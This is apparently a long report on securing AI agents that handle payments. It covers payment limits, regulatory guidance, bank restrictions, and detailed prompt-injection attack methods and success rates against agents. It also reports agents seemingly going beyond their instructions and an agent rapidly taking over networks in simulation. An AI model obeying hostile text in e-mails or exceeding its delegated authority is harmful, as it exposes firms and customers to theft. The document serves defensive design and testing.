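The usual remedy is to attach the authority to each request instead of to the program. An agent that holds a token for one invoice has no general power to pay that an outsider could exploit. If an outsider e-mails it instructions to pay a different account, the gateway rejects the payment because the token doesn't cover it. The outsider then has to tamper with whatever the token is based on, such as a purchase order or a supplier's record. Filtering hostile text before the agent reads it is a separate defence, and these controls should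 still work when the filter fails.

### Calculating the worst loss

The company can base its payment limits on its ordinary payments. It spends about €4 million over 21 working days, or €190,000 a day, so a cap of €300,000 a day leaves room for busy days. About 50 invoices a month come from new suppliers. At the average of €4,000 each, they come to about €9,500 a day, and the company limits payments to all new payees combined to €20,000 a day.

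Suppose a thief gains control of the agent's payment requests and nobody notices for two days.

| Limits in force | What the thief does | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Empties the account | €10 million |
| €300,000 a day in total | Reaches the cap on both days | €600,000 |
| The same, plus €20,000 a day for new payees | Has to use a new payee | €40,000 |
| The same two limits | Changes an old supplier's bank details, which the gateway doesn't treat as a new payee | €600,000 |

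The company in the earlier example could survive losing €60,000 but not €10 million, so a loss of €40,000 is the only one of these results that it could clearly survive.

Small details of the limits can change these figures. If the daily cap resets at midnight, a thief who starts at 23:50 on Monday can use up the caps for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday within 48 hours and take €900,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period avoids this. The cap also has to cover the whole account, since ten agents with separate caps of €300,000 could together send €3 million a day. The weekend gives a thief extra time, and most invoices can wait until Monday, so the company could set the limit to zero from Friday evening to Monday morning.

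The bank should enforce the total cap as well. The gateway holds the bank credential, so an intruder who takes over the gateway can ignore any limit that exists only there. If the bank doesn't offer a suitable limit, the company can have the gateway pay from a separate account that a person tops up with €300,000 at a time, so that it can't pay out more than the account holds.

The €40,000 figure also holds only if the thief needs a new payee. A dishonest supplier already on the list doesn't need one, and neither does an agent that exceeds its authority by paying real suppliers too early, although the company would probably get most of that money back. A separate limit for each supplier helps in both cases. If a cleaning company normally receives €4,000 a month, a monthly limit of €6,000 would cover nearly all of its real invoices.

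### Old suppliers with new accounts

The last row of the table describes a common kind of fraud. A thief poses as the cleaning company and sends an e-mail saying that it has changed banks. If the agent updates the account number, the gateway still treats the payee as a supplier the company has paid for ten years and doesn't apply the limit for new payees. The thief could again take up to €600,000 by doing the same with several large suppliers.

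The company can close this gap by defining a payee by its account number rather than its name. A supplier that changes its bank details then counts as new until a clerk confirms the change by calling a phone number already on file. The agent must not be able to edit the phone numbers either, because a careful thief would get it to change the number first. If ten suppliers change banks each month and each call takes ten minutes, the extra work takes less than two hours a month.

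Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the name on a transfer with the name of the account holder and warn the payer if the two differ. But the payer can ignore the warning, and businesses that send payments in bulk can opt out of the check. The gateway should therefore stop a payment when the names don't match, instead of leaving the agent to interpret the warning.

### What the Financial Stability Board changed

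Many of these controls appeared in the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft, which recommended identifiers for individual agents, least privilege, and permissions that adjust to the circumstances. For agents that carry out transactions, the draft listed human or dual approval above a certain value, records of their actions, and restrictions on their direct access to payment systems. The final guidance of 15 October, which CNA summarised, shifted the emphasis, partly in response to industry comments.

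| Question | June draft | JPMorgan and the Global Financial Markets Association | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should a person approve? | At suitable checkpoints, such as above a set value | When the risk justifies it | When clear, risk-based triggers apply |
| How closely should people supervise? | In proportion to risk, autonomy and complexity | The same, with automated checks where they work | The same, with more intensive supervision "critical" for higher-risk uses |
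| Should firms treat agents as "synthetic employees"? | Yes, as the use of agents grows | No | The Board removed the advice |

A firm can base a trigger on other signs of risk as well as a set value. For the invoice agent, a payment of €3,000 to an account added yesterday deserves more attention than one of €30,000 to a long-standing supplier. JPMorgan's letter suggests considering an action's consequences, sensitivity and effect on outsiders, and whether anyone can reverse it. On that basis, an instant transfer has a stronger case for approval than an ordinary one, because the company has less chance of stopping it.

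The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and other financial firms, asked the Board to avoid suggesting that every use of AI needs human oversight. It wanted supervisors to judge oversight by whether it works in practice. The argument is sound because a clerk who approves everything adds cost without stopping any harmful action, though GFMA's members would also save money if they needed fewer reviewers.

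The Board's original advice about synthetic employees would have had firms adapt their personnel procedures to agents. Some procedures carry over well, such as giving each new employee an individual login and revoking it when they leave. Others depend on human motives and judgement. An employee usually knows that splitting an invoice to avoid approval is cheating, and may fear dismissal. An employee with a good six-month record will probably behave much the same next month, whereas a model update can change an agent overnight.

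JPMorgan and GFMA objected to the phrase "synthetic employees" in nearly identical sentences, and JPMorgan said it supported many of the trade associations' comments, so their objections probably count as one opinion.

The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Skadden expected the June version to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). Another law firm, Orrick (2026), noted that the Board had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier models, though some would help. The consultancy Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the draft treated oversight as a firm's internal affair and left out what happens to customers' payment rights when an agent acts on their accounts.

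### When human approval works

A person can catch a bad payment only by knowing something the agent doesn't, or by checking something the agent can't change. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "cleaning, €3,900, matches order", the clerk will approve a thief's payment as readily as a legitimate one. The screen should show the amount and account number the gateway is about to use, and the date that account number last changed. People are good at noticing that a project ended last year or that a supplier doesn't do this kind of work, but software is better at comparing long account numbers and adding up many small payments.

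Reviewers who have to approve too many payments start clicking through them without checking. Suppose 850 of the company's 1,000 monthly payments are below €5,000, 110 are between €5,000 and €20,000, and 40 are larger. Requiring approval for payments of €5,000 or more would then mean 150 reviews a month, while requiring it only above €20,000 would mean 40.

| Payments that need approval | Reviews a month | Reviews per working day | Share of the money reviewed |
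|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 100% |
| Above €5,000 | 150 | 7 | 66% |
| Above €20,000 | 40 | 2 | 33% |

A clerk who reviews all 1,000 payments and encounters one fraud a month will probably learn to expect the next payment to be fine. Reviewing fewer payments may therefore catch more fraud. Suppose the company sends a clerk only the 40 large payments, the 50 to new suppliers and about ten to suppliers with changed bank details. If those 100 payments include 80% of the frauds and the clerk catches 90% of those frauds, the company stops 72% of all frauds. If the same clerk hurries through all 1,000 payments, the company might stop only 20%. These detection rates are invented, so a firm would have to measure its own.

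A reviewer's approval rate is a weak measure of how well they catch bad payments. If only one payment in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The Board's draft and JPMorgan both suggest looking for reviewers who approve everything, but a better test is to insert harmless false payments and count how many the reviewer stops. Airports do something similar when they add fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners examine.

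A firm can set a first threshold by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. If a review costs c, the chance that a payment is bad is p, and the reviewer catches a share d of bad payments, then a review is worthwhile for payments above c / (p × d). For example, if a review costs €2 and catches 80% of bad payments, the threshold for known accounts is €25,000 when one payment in 10,000 is bad. The threshold for new accounts is €1,250 when one payment in 500 is bad. New accounts should therefore have a much lower threshold than known ones.

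This calculation deals with average losses. A thief who knows the threshold will stay just below it, so the firm still needs the daily caps to limit the worst loss. It also has to give approvers enough time. The firm could hold any payment that nobody has approved by the end of the day and accept that it will occasionally pay an invoice late. If the software releases such payments automatically, a thief only has to wait until the clerk is busy.

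### Signed payment mandates

The invoice agent works for one company, which can run the gateway and keep the records itself. A consumer's shopping assistant deals with shops, card networks and banks that don't know it, so signed payment mandates are meant to show them what the customer allowed.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to find a washing machine. The shop signs an offer stating the exact model and price, and the customer approves it by signing with a secret key stored on her phone. Her signature matches only that text, so if somebody changes €600 to €6,000, anyone who checks the signature will see that it no longer fits. She can also sign in advance, for instance to buy the machine if its price falls below €500 within two weeks, and the assistant can then complete the purchase while she is asleep. The card network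 and the bank also receive a signed record showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is designed to help shops distinguish approved agents from malicious programs. The agent signs its request to the shop's website. The signature is valid only for that shop and for a short time, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. Visa's wider programme for agent payments also replaces the card number with a token for the agent and lets customers set spending limits.

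Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, similarly registers agents and gives them tokens instead of card numbers. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google added a system called Verifiable Intent. It links the customer's identity, instructions and final purchase in one signed record and lets each party see only the part it needs.

These mandates reduce the confused deputy problem because they set limits on the agent's spending that others can check. But the terms a customer signs may be broader than what she wants. If she signed for any washing machine under €500, a hostile web page could steer the assistant to a worthless one for €499 without breaching the mandate. A narrower mandate would prevent this, but the customer would have to specify more in advance or approve more offers herself. She may then start approving offers without reading them, as the clerk did.

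The schemes also don't settle who pays when something goes wrong. A mandate is good evidence that the customer set a limit of €500, but a law or contract still has to determine whether the shop, the bank, the assistant's developer or the customer bears the loss from a bad purchase within that limit. A thief who takes over the customer's phone may be able to sign a valid mandate. A correctly signed mandate can also name the wrong account, so the company with the invoice agent would still have to confirm its suppliers' bank details.

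### Banks that shut out customers' agents

Many customers don't use any of these schemes and instead give an assistant their banking password. In October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched an assistant called Muse, several large American banks moved to stop customers from doing this or to make them bear the risk. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) and The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) describe the banks' positions.

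| Bank | Measure | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks outside agents from acting in accounts | Read-only access to data through approved services |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only access |
| Bank of America | Limits access while it works out who is liable | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
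| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing connections that can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | Puts the risk on the customer under terms effective from 24 November | Agents, at the customer's own risk |

Morgan Stanley also began blocking outside agents. Global News' *AI agents banned by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* (2026) reports that some of Canada's biggest banks banned them and others took first steps to limit them.

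The security case against sharing passwords with agents is strong. An agent that logs in as the customer has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. The bank can't apply any of the six steps to an agent it can't tell from a person. Sharing the login also defeats the purpose of a second identity check. Criminals already run fake agents to collect login details. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, warned of "rogue agents" and said "there could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

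There is much less evidence of actual harm. Axios reported that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to go beyond their instructions, but Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That is few for a large brokerage, but the count omits any agents Schwab failed to recognise. The banks are acting mostly on a foreseeable risk, which is reasonable when a bad transfer may be irreversible.

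Critics suspect that the banks are also protecting their profits. American current accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while an assistant could move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would then earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. According to The Paypers, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

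Centrum.cz's *Amazon, banky i aerolinky zavírají dveře AI agentům* (2026) reports that companies that block other firms' agents are developing their own for similar tasks. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan, for instance, is building Smart Cash, a tool that moves customers' idle money. A bank has little reason to build an assistant that recommends a competitor's savings account. The customers who would benefit most from an independent assistant may be those who never compare rates themselves.

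The banks can reply that assistants could also speed up a bank run, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. But a daily limit on assistants' transfers would reduce the danger of a faster run and still let a customer switch to a better account over several days or weeks.

American law doesn't yet settle how much access banks must give. A 2024 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have made banks share account data free of charge with services the customer had authorised. A court blocked its enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for government review. Open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who counts as a customer's representative. The rule mainly covers data, so even a favourable version might not give agents a right to make payments.

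European Union law lets licensed payment services start a transfer from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and banks can accept these payments without giving the services a password that gives full access to the account. For most online payments, the customer has to confirm with a code tied to the amount and the payee. An AI assistant could prepare such a payment and leave the customer to confirm it. This wouldn't suit customers who want the assistant to act alone, but it would preserve most of their choice between banks.

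Blocking password logins is therefore justified, but barring all outside agents from making payments gets harder to defend the longer it lasts. JPMorgan has given no date for direct access. Wells Fargo's approach leaves customers more choice but may protect them least, because an agent can still use all of the customer's permissions and the bank treats everything the agent does as authorised. JPMorgan's new terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, likewise treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer gave it access. Banks have less reason to build separate limits for agents if they don't bear the losses.

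One way to test a bank's motives is to see whether it gives an independent assistant the same rights as its own when both meet the same security requirements. JPMorgan's letter to the Financial Stability Board lists most of what connecting an independent assistant would require, including a separate identity for each agent, narrowly delegated authority, checks on each action and a way to revoke access.

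## Keeping hostile content from directing an agent

Narrow permissions and payment caps limit the damage after a stranger's e-mail misleads an agent, but firms also want to keep the agent from being misled. Developers have made such attacks much harder, but nobody has found a way to prevent them completely when the same model reads the hostile text and chooses the actions.

### Instructions and data in one stream

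The invoice agent's model receives the company's instructions and the text of each e-mail in one stream, and predicts the next token. The company can label the e-mail as data, but the label is also text, and training has only made the model likely to follow it.

Databases once had a problem that looks the same. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a customer and pastes whatever they type into an SQL command. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, and the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database only compares the text with its list of names.

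In December 2025, the NCSC's David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why he doubts that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection was. Databases already treat commands and stored values differently, so programmers only had to enforce that boundary. A language model has no such boundary, because it uses all text in the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark outside text as data or scan it for attacks, but all of these add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

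He therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem. Programmers could fix Tymshare's compiler, but he says they can only make a language model less likely to be confused and limit the consequences. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model. OpenAI also conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

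This is a good argument that the weakness will last, but it doesn't show how much the weakness matters. If only one hostile e-mail in a billion succeeded, most firms could ignore the weakness, so the success rate has to be measured in tests.

### Success rates in tests

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard test environment, simulates four workplaces in which an agent does ordinary tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attack. The banking workplace has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each task is paired with each goal, which gives 144 of the environment's 629 test cases. A program, rather than an AI judge, determines whether the attack worked by checking the final state of the simulated accounts. One simple, general-purpose attack succeeded against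 GPT-4o, then a leading model, in up to 47.7% of cases across the four workplaces.

AgentDojo began with a small set of ready-made attacks, but real attackers invent new ones. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public attack competition with AISI's support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by nearly 2,000 participants against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules at least once in every scenario. The paper's own rates are higher because they divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, attacks hidden in material the agent read, the kind the invoice agent faces, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

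*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Gray Swan competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

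These rates overstate the risk in one respect, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, while a criminal who writes to a company usually has to guess both. But they also understate it, because they leave out attacks that worked but showed up in the agent's final message. Counting those, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. For a payment, the hidden attacks are the worst, because a clerk who reads only the agent's summary will see no sign of them.

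The competition was only partly independent of the companies it tested, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. But Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, which made it harder to favour one developer.

Developers also publish success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards from 2026 are the most detailed.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Success after repeated attempts |
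|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| The same, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.8 using a browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | Not given |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.5% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
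| Muse Spark, Gray Swan's benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 |

The browser results come from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, and the screen results from an earlier VentureBeat article. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's July card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

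Attack success rates from different tests aren't comparable, and within one test they depend heavily on the setting. Safeguards outside the model cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, so a company that builds its own agent needs to know whether it gets those safeguards or only the model. The type of work matters too. When Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted programming environment, all 200 attack attempts failed.

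The Gray Swan rows are the fairest comparison between developers, though Anthropic chose to publish a table in which its own model came first. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 doesn't allow a similar comparison because it covers only known attacks on one kind of connection. Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. That is a big improvement, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small failure rate. All these figures predate Astra.

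### Many e-mails, one success

A low attack success rate can be misleading because an attacker may try again. If each hostile e-mail succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At 0.2%, Opus 5's rate for a single attempt, the chance would be 10% with 50 e-mails and 86% with 1,000. E-mails cost almost nothing to send, so a patient attacker can make up for a low success rate by sending more of them.

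Real attempts aren't fully independent, and measured success rates tend to rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail every time in others, a difference hidden by the average.

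The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, still well short of 100%. This offers a company little reassurance, because it doesn't know in advance which kind of scenario its agent resembles.

An attacker who learns from failures does better than one who repeats the same message, because p in the formula rises with each attempt. If the first e-mail has a 2% chance of success and each failure raises the next e-mail's chance by one percentage point, ten e-mails give a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% without learning.

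Attacks designed for a specific agent can succeed far more often than known attacks. CAISI and AISI designed attacks for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. That model is two generations old, but the experiment shows that an agent can resist known attacks fairly well and still be vulnerable to new ones.

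A criminal can also set up a similar agent, test thousands of messages on it in private and send the company only the best one. Choosing an unusual model doesn't fully prevent this, because an attack developed on one model can work on others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack in their competition, 44–81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

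A company can at least make it harder for attackers to learn from their attempts. If its agent answers every e-mail automatically, each reply may give the attacker a hint about what nearly worked. David C recommends logging failed tool requests, since an attacker who is still refining an attack is likely to cause some. If the gateway refuses the invoice agent's payment request because the account isn't on file, someone should read the e-mail that led to the request.

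### Training, labels and filters

Most defences try to lower p. Developers train models on example attacks so that the models learn to ignore them. The company's own programmers can label outside text as data or repeat the original task after each e-mail. A filter, usually a small separate model, can scan what the agent reads and block anything that looks like an attack.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of these defences, some designed against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. For most of the 12, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence. They used automated searches that kept improving on earlier attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adapted attacks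 succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Two methods that label outside text or repeat the task let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office instructions, which a filter can't block without also blocking a lot of real mail.

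The retest was deliberately harsh. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and the automated search against the filters used each filter's confidence score, which a criminal normally can't see. But people with limited information also succeeded. In one selected set of scenarios, the human participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These defences still have some value. Opus 5's low rates came from tests that included strong attacks, and Nasr and colleagues themselves think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. But a company should be wary of a product that claims to stop prompt injection. It should also account for false alarms. In AgentDojo, a filter stopped so many harmless tasks that the agent became markedly less useful. If a filter wrongly held back 3% of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices, a clerk would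 have to handle 30 extra invoices a month.

### Deciding before reading

Another approach is to limit what a model can do if hostile text misleads it. In the simplest version in AgentDojo, the agent chooses its tools before it reads anything from outside. An agent asked to summarise e-mails picks only the tool for reading them, so it can't send money even if an e-mail tells it to. This reduced the attackers' success rate to 7.5%.

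Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs doesn't help the invoice agent much, because making payments is part of its job. In 17% of AgentDojo's test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The method also fails when the agent has to read something before it can select its tools.

David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. A stranger may send the company an invoice but may not approve its payment, so a model reading a stranger's e-mail should only be able to record an invoice. Another part of the system then has to decide on the payment without reading the e-mail.

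CaMeL is a detailed design of this kind. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, including two of AgentDojo's creators, published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a written plan line by line. If the company asked it to pay the day's invoices, it would work as follows.

1. The first model, the planner, sees the company's request and a list of tools, but none of the e-mails. It writes the plan as a short program: for each new e-mail, find the order number and the amount, look up the purchase order, and pay the supplier's account on file if the amounts match.
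2. The interpreter starts to run the plan. When it reaches an e-mail, it hands the text to the second model, the reader. The reader has no tools and can only fill in the fields that the plan asks for.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin. The amount carries the label "from an outside e-mail", and the account number carries the label "from supplier records".
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the company has written. One rule might allow payments only to account numbers from supplier records. If an action breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks a person.

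Suppose an e-mail contains an instruction to send customer records to a website. The planner never receives the instruction, and the reader can't act on it. The plan has no step for sending records, so the interpreter has nothing to run. The design guarantees which steps can run, however the attacker words the e-mail, as long as the interpreter and the rules contain no mistakes.

The guarantee doesn't cover the values the reader returns, so a hostile e-mail can still make it return a false amount or somebody else's order number. With the rules above, the worst result is that the company pays a real supplier too early or too much. A rule that capped the amount at the value of the purchase order would prevent most overpayments. The guarantee also fails if a clerk copies text from a hostile e-mail into the request, because the planner treats everything in the request as the company's own words.

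CaMeL goes beyond the earlier controls because it tracks where information came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on how companies could use the design, gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing e-mail. An injected instruction could make the agent send confidential data in a plausible e-mail, and the sandbox would not block it. CaMeL can allow the e-mail but keep customer records out of it.

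CaMeL is less flexible than an ordinary agent because its planner has to write the plan without knowing what the e-mails contain. If a supplier writes that half the goods arrived broken and proposes a credit against next month's bill, an ordinary agent might sort it out, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already has a branch for credits. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules, and if they are too strict, a clerk will have to answer too many questions.

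On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The gap would probably be smaller for an invoice agent, because most invoices follow the same few steps. It might be much larger for a general office assistant that people ask to "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the plans. Python programs are hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any proof about where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end. Even more simply, a company with one invoice agent can have its programmers write the plan once, by hand, and use a model only as the reader.

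Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as blocking indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their 2026 results that training models isn't enough, and that developers also need designs that restrict agents and keep untrusted text out of decisions about what to do next.

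### What payment authority should depend on

The defences differ in what an attacker gains from persistence.

| Defence | Effect | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Lowers the success rate | New or adapted attacks |
| Labelling text or repeating the task | Lowers the success rate | Attacks adapted to the method |
| Filters | Lower the success rate, with some false alarms | Messages that look routine |
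| Choosing tools before reading | Removes every action that needs another tool | Misuse of the chosen tools |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Remove unplanned steps and actions that break a rule | False values that the rules allow |

If the invoice agent relies on a well-trained model alone, cutting attacks' success rate from 20% to 0.2% makes an attacker wait longer but does not reduce the company's possible loss. If the system can pay only accounts in the supplier records, sending 1,000 e-mails instead of one does not improve a stranger's chance of getting paid at a new account. The agent's authority to pay should therefore depend on defences that make actions impossible, such as the one-invoice token the payment gateway already uses.

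Training and filters matter most for harm that involves no forbidden action. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that persuades an agent to recommend that hotel. The agent takes every step the user wanted but still gives bad advice. A company that asks its agent to compare three suppliers' quotes runs the same risk, and no rule about account numbers would prevent it. A more resistant model reduces this risk, but a person should also read the quotes when the contract is large.

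## Testing the controls, stopping an attack and recovering

Before the company gives its invoice agent a live credential, it can test the agent with 300 different hostile e-mails in a copy of the company's systems. If none of them leads to a payment to the wrong account, that is good but limited evidence that the agent can resist such attacks.

### What a clean test proves

If each hostile e-mail independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of a clean run, in which all 300 fail, is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a true success rate of 2%, a clean run would happen only about once in 430 tests, so the company can rule that rate out, but it can't rule out 0.5%, where a clean run would happen 22% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 0.99%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate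 is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives a quick approximation of this limit.

At a success rate of 0.99%, another 50 hostile e-mails would have a 39% chance of at least one success. That rate is the upper limit from the test, and the true rate may be far lower. But the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a single success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

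The attempts also have to be independent. If the testers thought of ten attacks and wrote 30 versions of each, and the versions of an attack tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts than 300. If ten attempts all fail, the company can rule out only success rates above 26%.

To test a fixed rule, the company should instead try each case the rule has to cover, such as a payment one cent over the limit, two agents paying at the same moment, or a supplier whose bank details changed that morning. Repeating the same case adds no information, because if the payment gateway refuses one payment to an unconfirmed account, it will refuse the next 299 for the same reason.

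Either result applies only to the system the company tested. A new model may react differently to the same e-mail, and a new tool or permission may turn a harmless mistake into an expensive one. The company has to repeat the test after each change and should ask its supplier not to update the model without notice. Some behaviour will still appear only in use. A former official of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, makes this point in Reuters' *米大手銀行、AIエージェントの暴走防止で管理強化 OpenAI事案を受け* and says that banks now put much more weight on monitoring agents after deployment.

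### From scoping to remediation

Testing one agent reveals little about the bank around it, so supervisors rely on threat-led penetration tests to assess the bank as a whole. The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires such tests from the financial firms that authorities select.

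Suppose a bank wants to know whether an intruder could send large payments. It first appoints a small control team, and almost no one else in the bank knows about the test. The team and the supervisors agree on which services and systems the testers will attack. An outside intelligence company then studies which criminals or states would want to attack the bank, what methods they use and what they could learn about the bank from public sources. The company turns the most plausible threats into scenarios.

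The testers carry out these scenarios on the bank's live systems, which its security staff defend without knowing that the intruders are testers. The control team can halt the test if it endangers customers. If the testers can't get past the first barrier, the team can let them through so that the bank still learns how well its inner defences work. Afterwards the testers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a remediation plan that says who will fix each weakness and by when.

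| | CBEST | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A supervisory programme | A legal duty for selected firms |
| Interval | Supervisors decide | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| Testers | Accredited outside companies | Outside companies, though some firms may sometimes use their own staff |
| Length of the attack | Agreed for each test | At least 12 weeks |
| Follow-up | Supervisors monitor the remediation plan | The same, plus a certificate from the authority |

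A bank shouldn't conclude much from one failed test attack because, by the calculation above, a single failure is consistent with an attack success rate of up to 95%. The test is useful for finding weaknesses and for measuring how quickly the defenders noticed the attack.

### Tests with agents on either side

Human testers with 12 weeks can work slowly and quietly. An agent might go from a foothold to control of a network in about 15 hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did in AISI's simulation. A security team that takes two days to confirm an alert might still catch the humans but would be too late to stop the agent. Tests therefore need to measure the defenders' response in minutes and hours, including at night and on public holidays. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the chair of the European Central Bank (ECB) supervisory board to the heads of the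 euro area's largest banks, recommends exercises that simulate fast, high-volume attacks, widespread intrusion through zero-day vulnerabilities and the loss of a cloud service.

Three years is also a long time between tests. AISI estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow about 200-fold between one test and the next. A bank could keep the full exercise on its three-year cycle and have an agent retry the most dangerous attack routes every month. After the incidents at Irregular, nobody should run an attacking agent on a live network without a list of permitted targets, an external block on all others and a person who can stop it.

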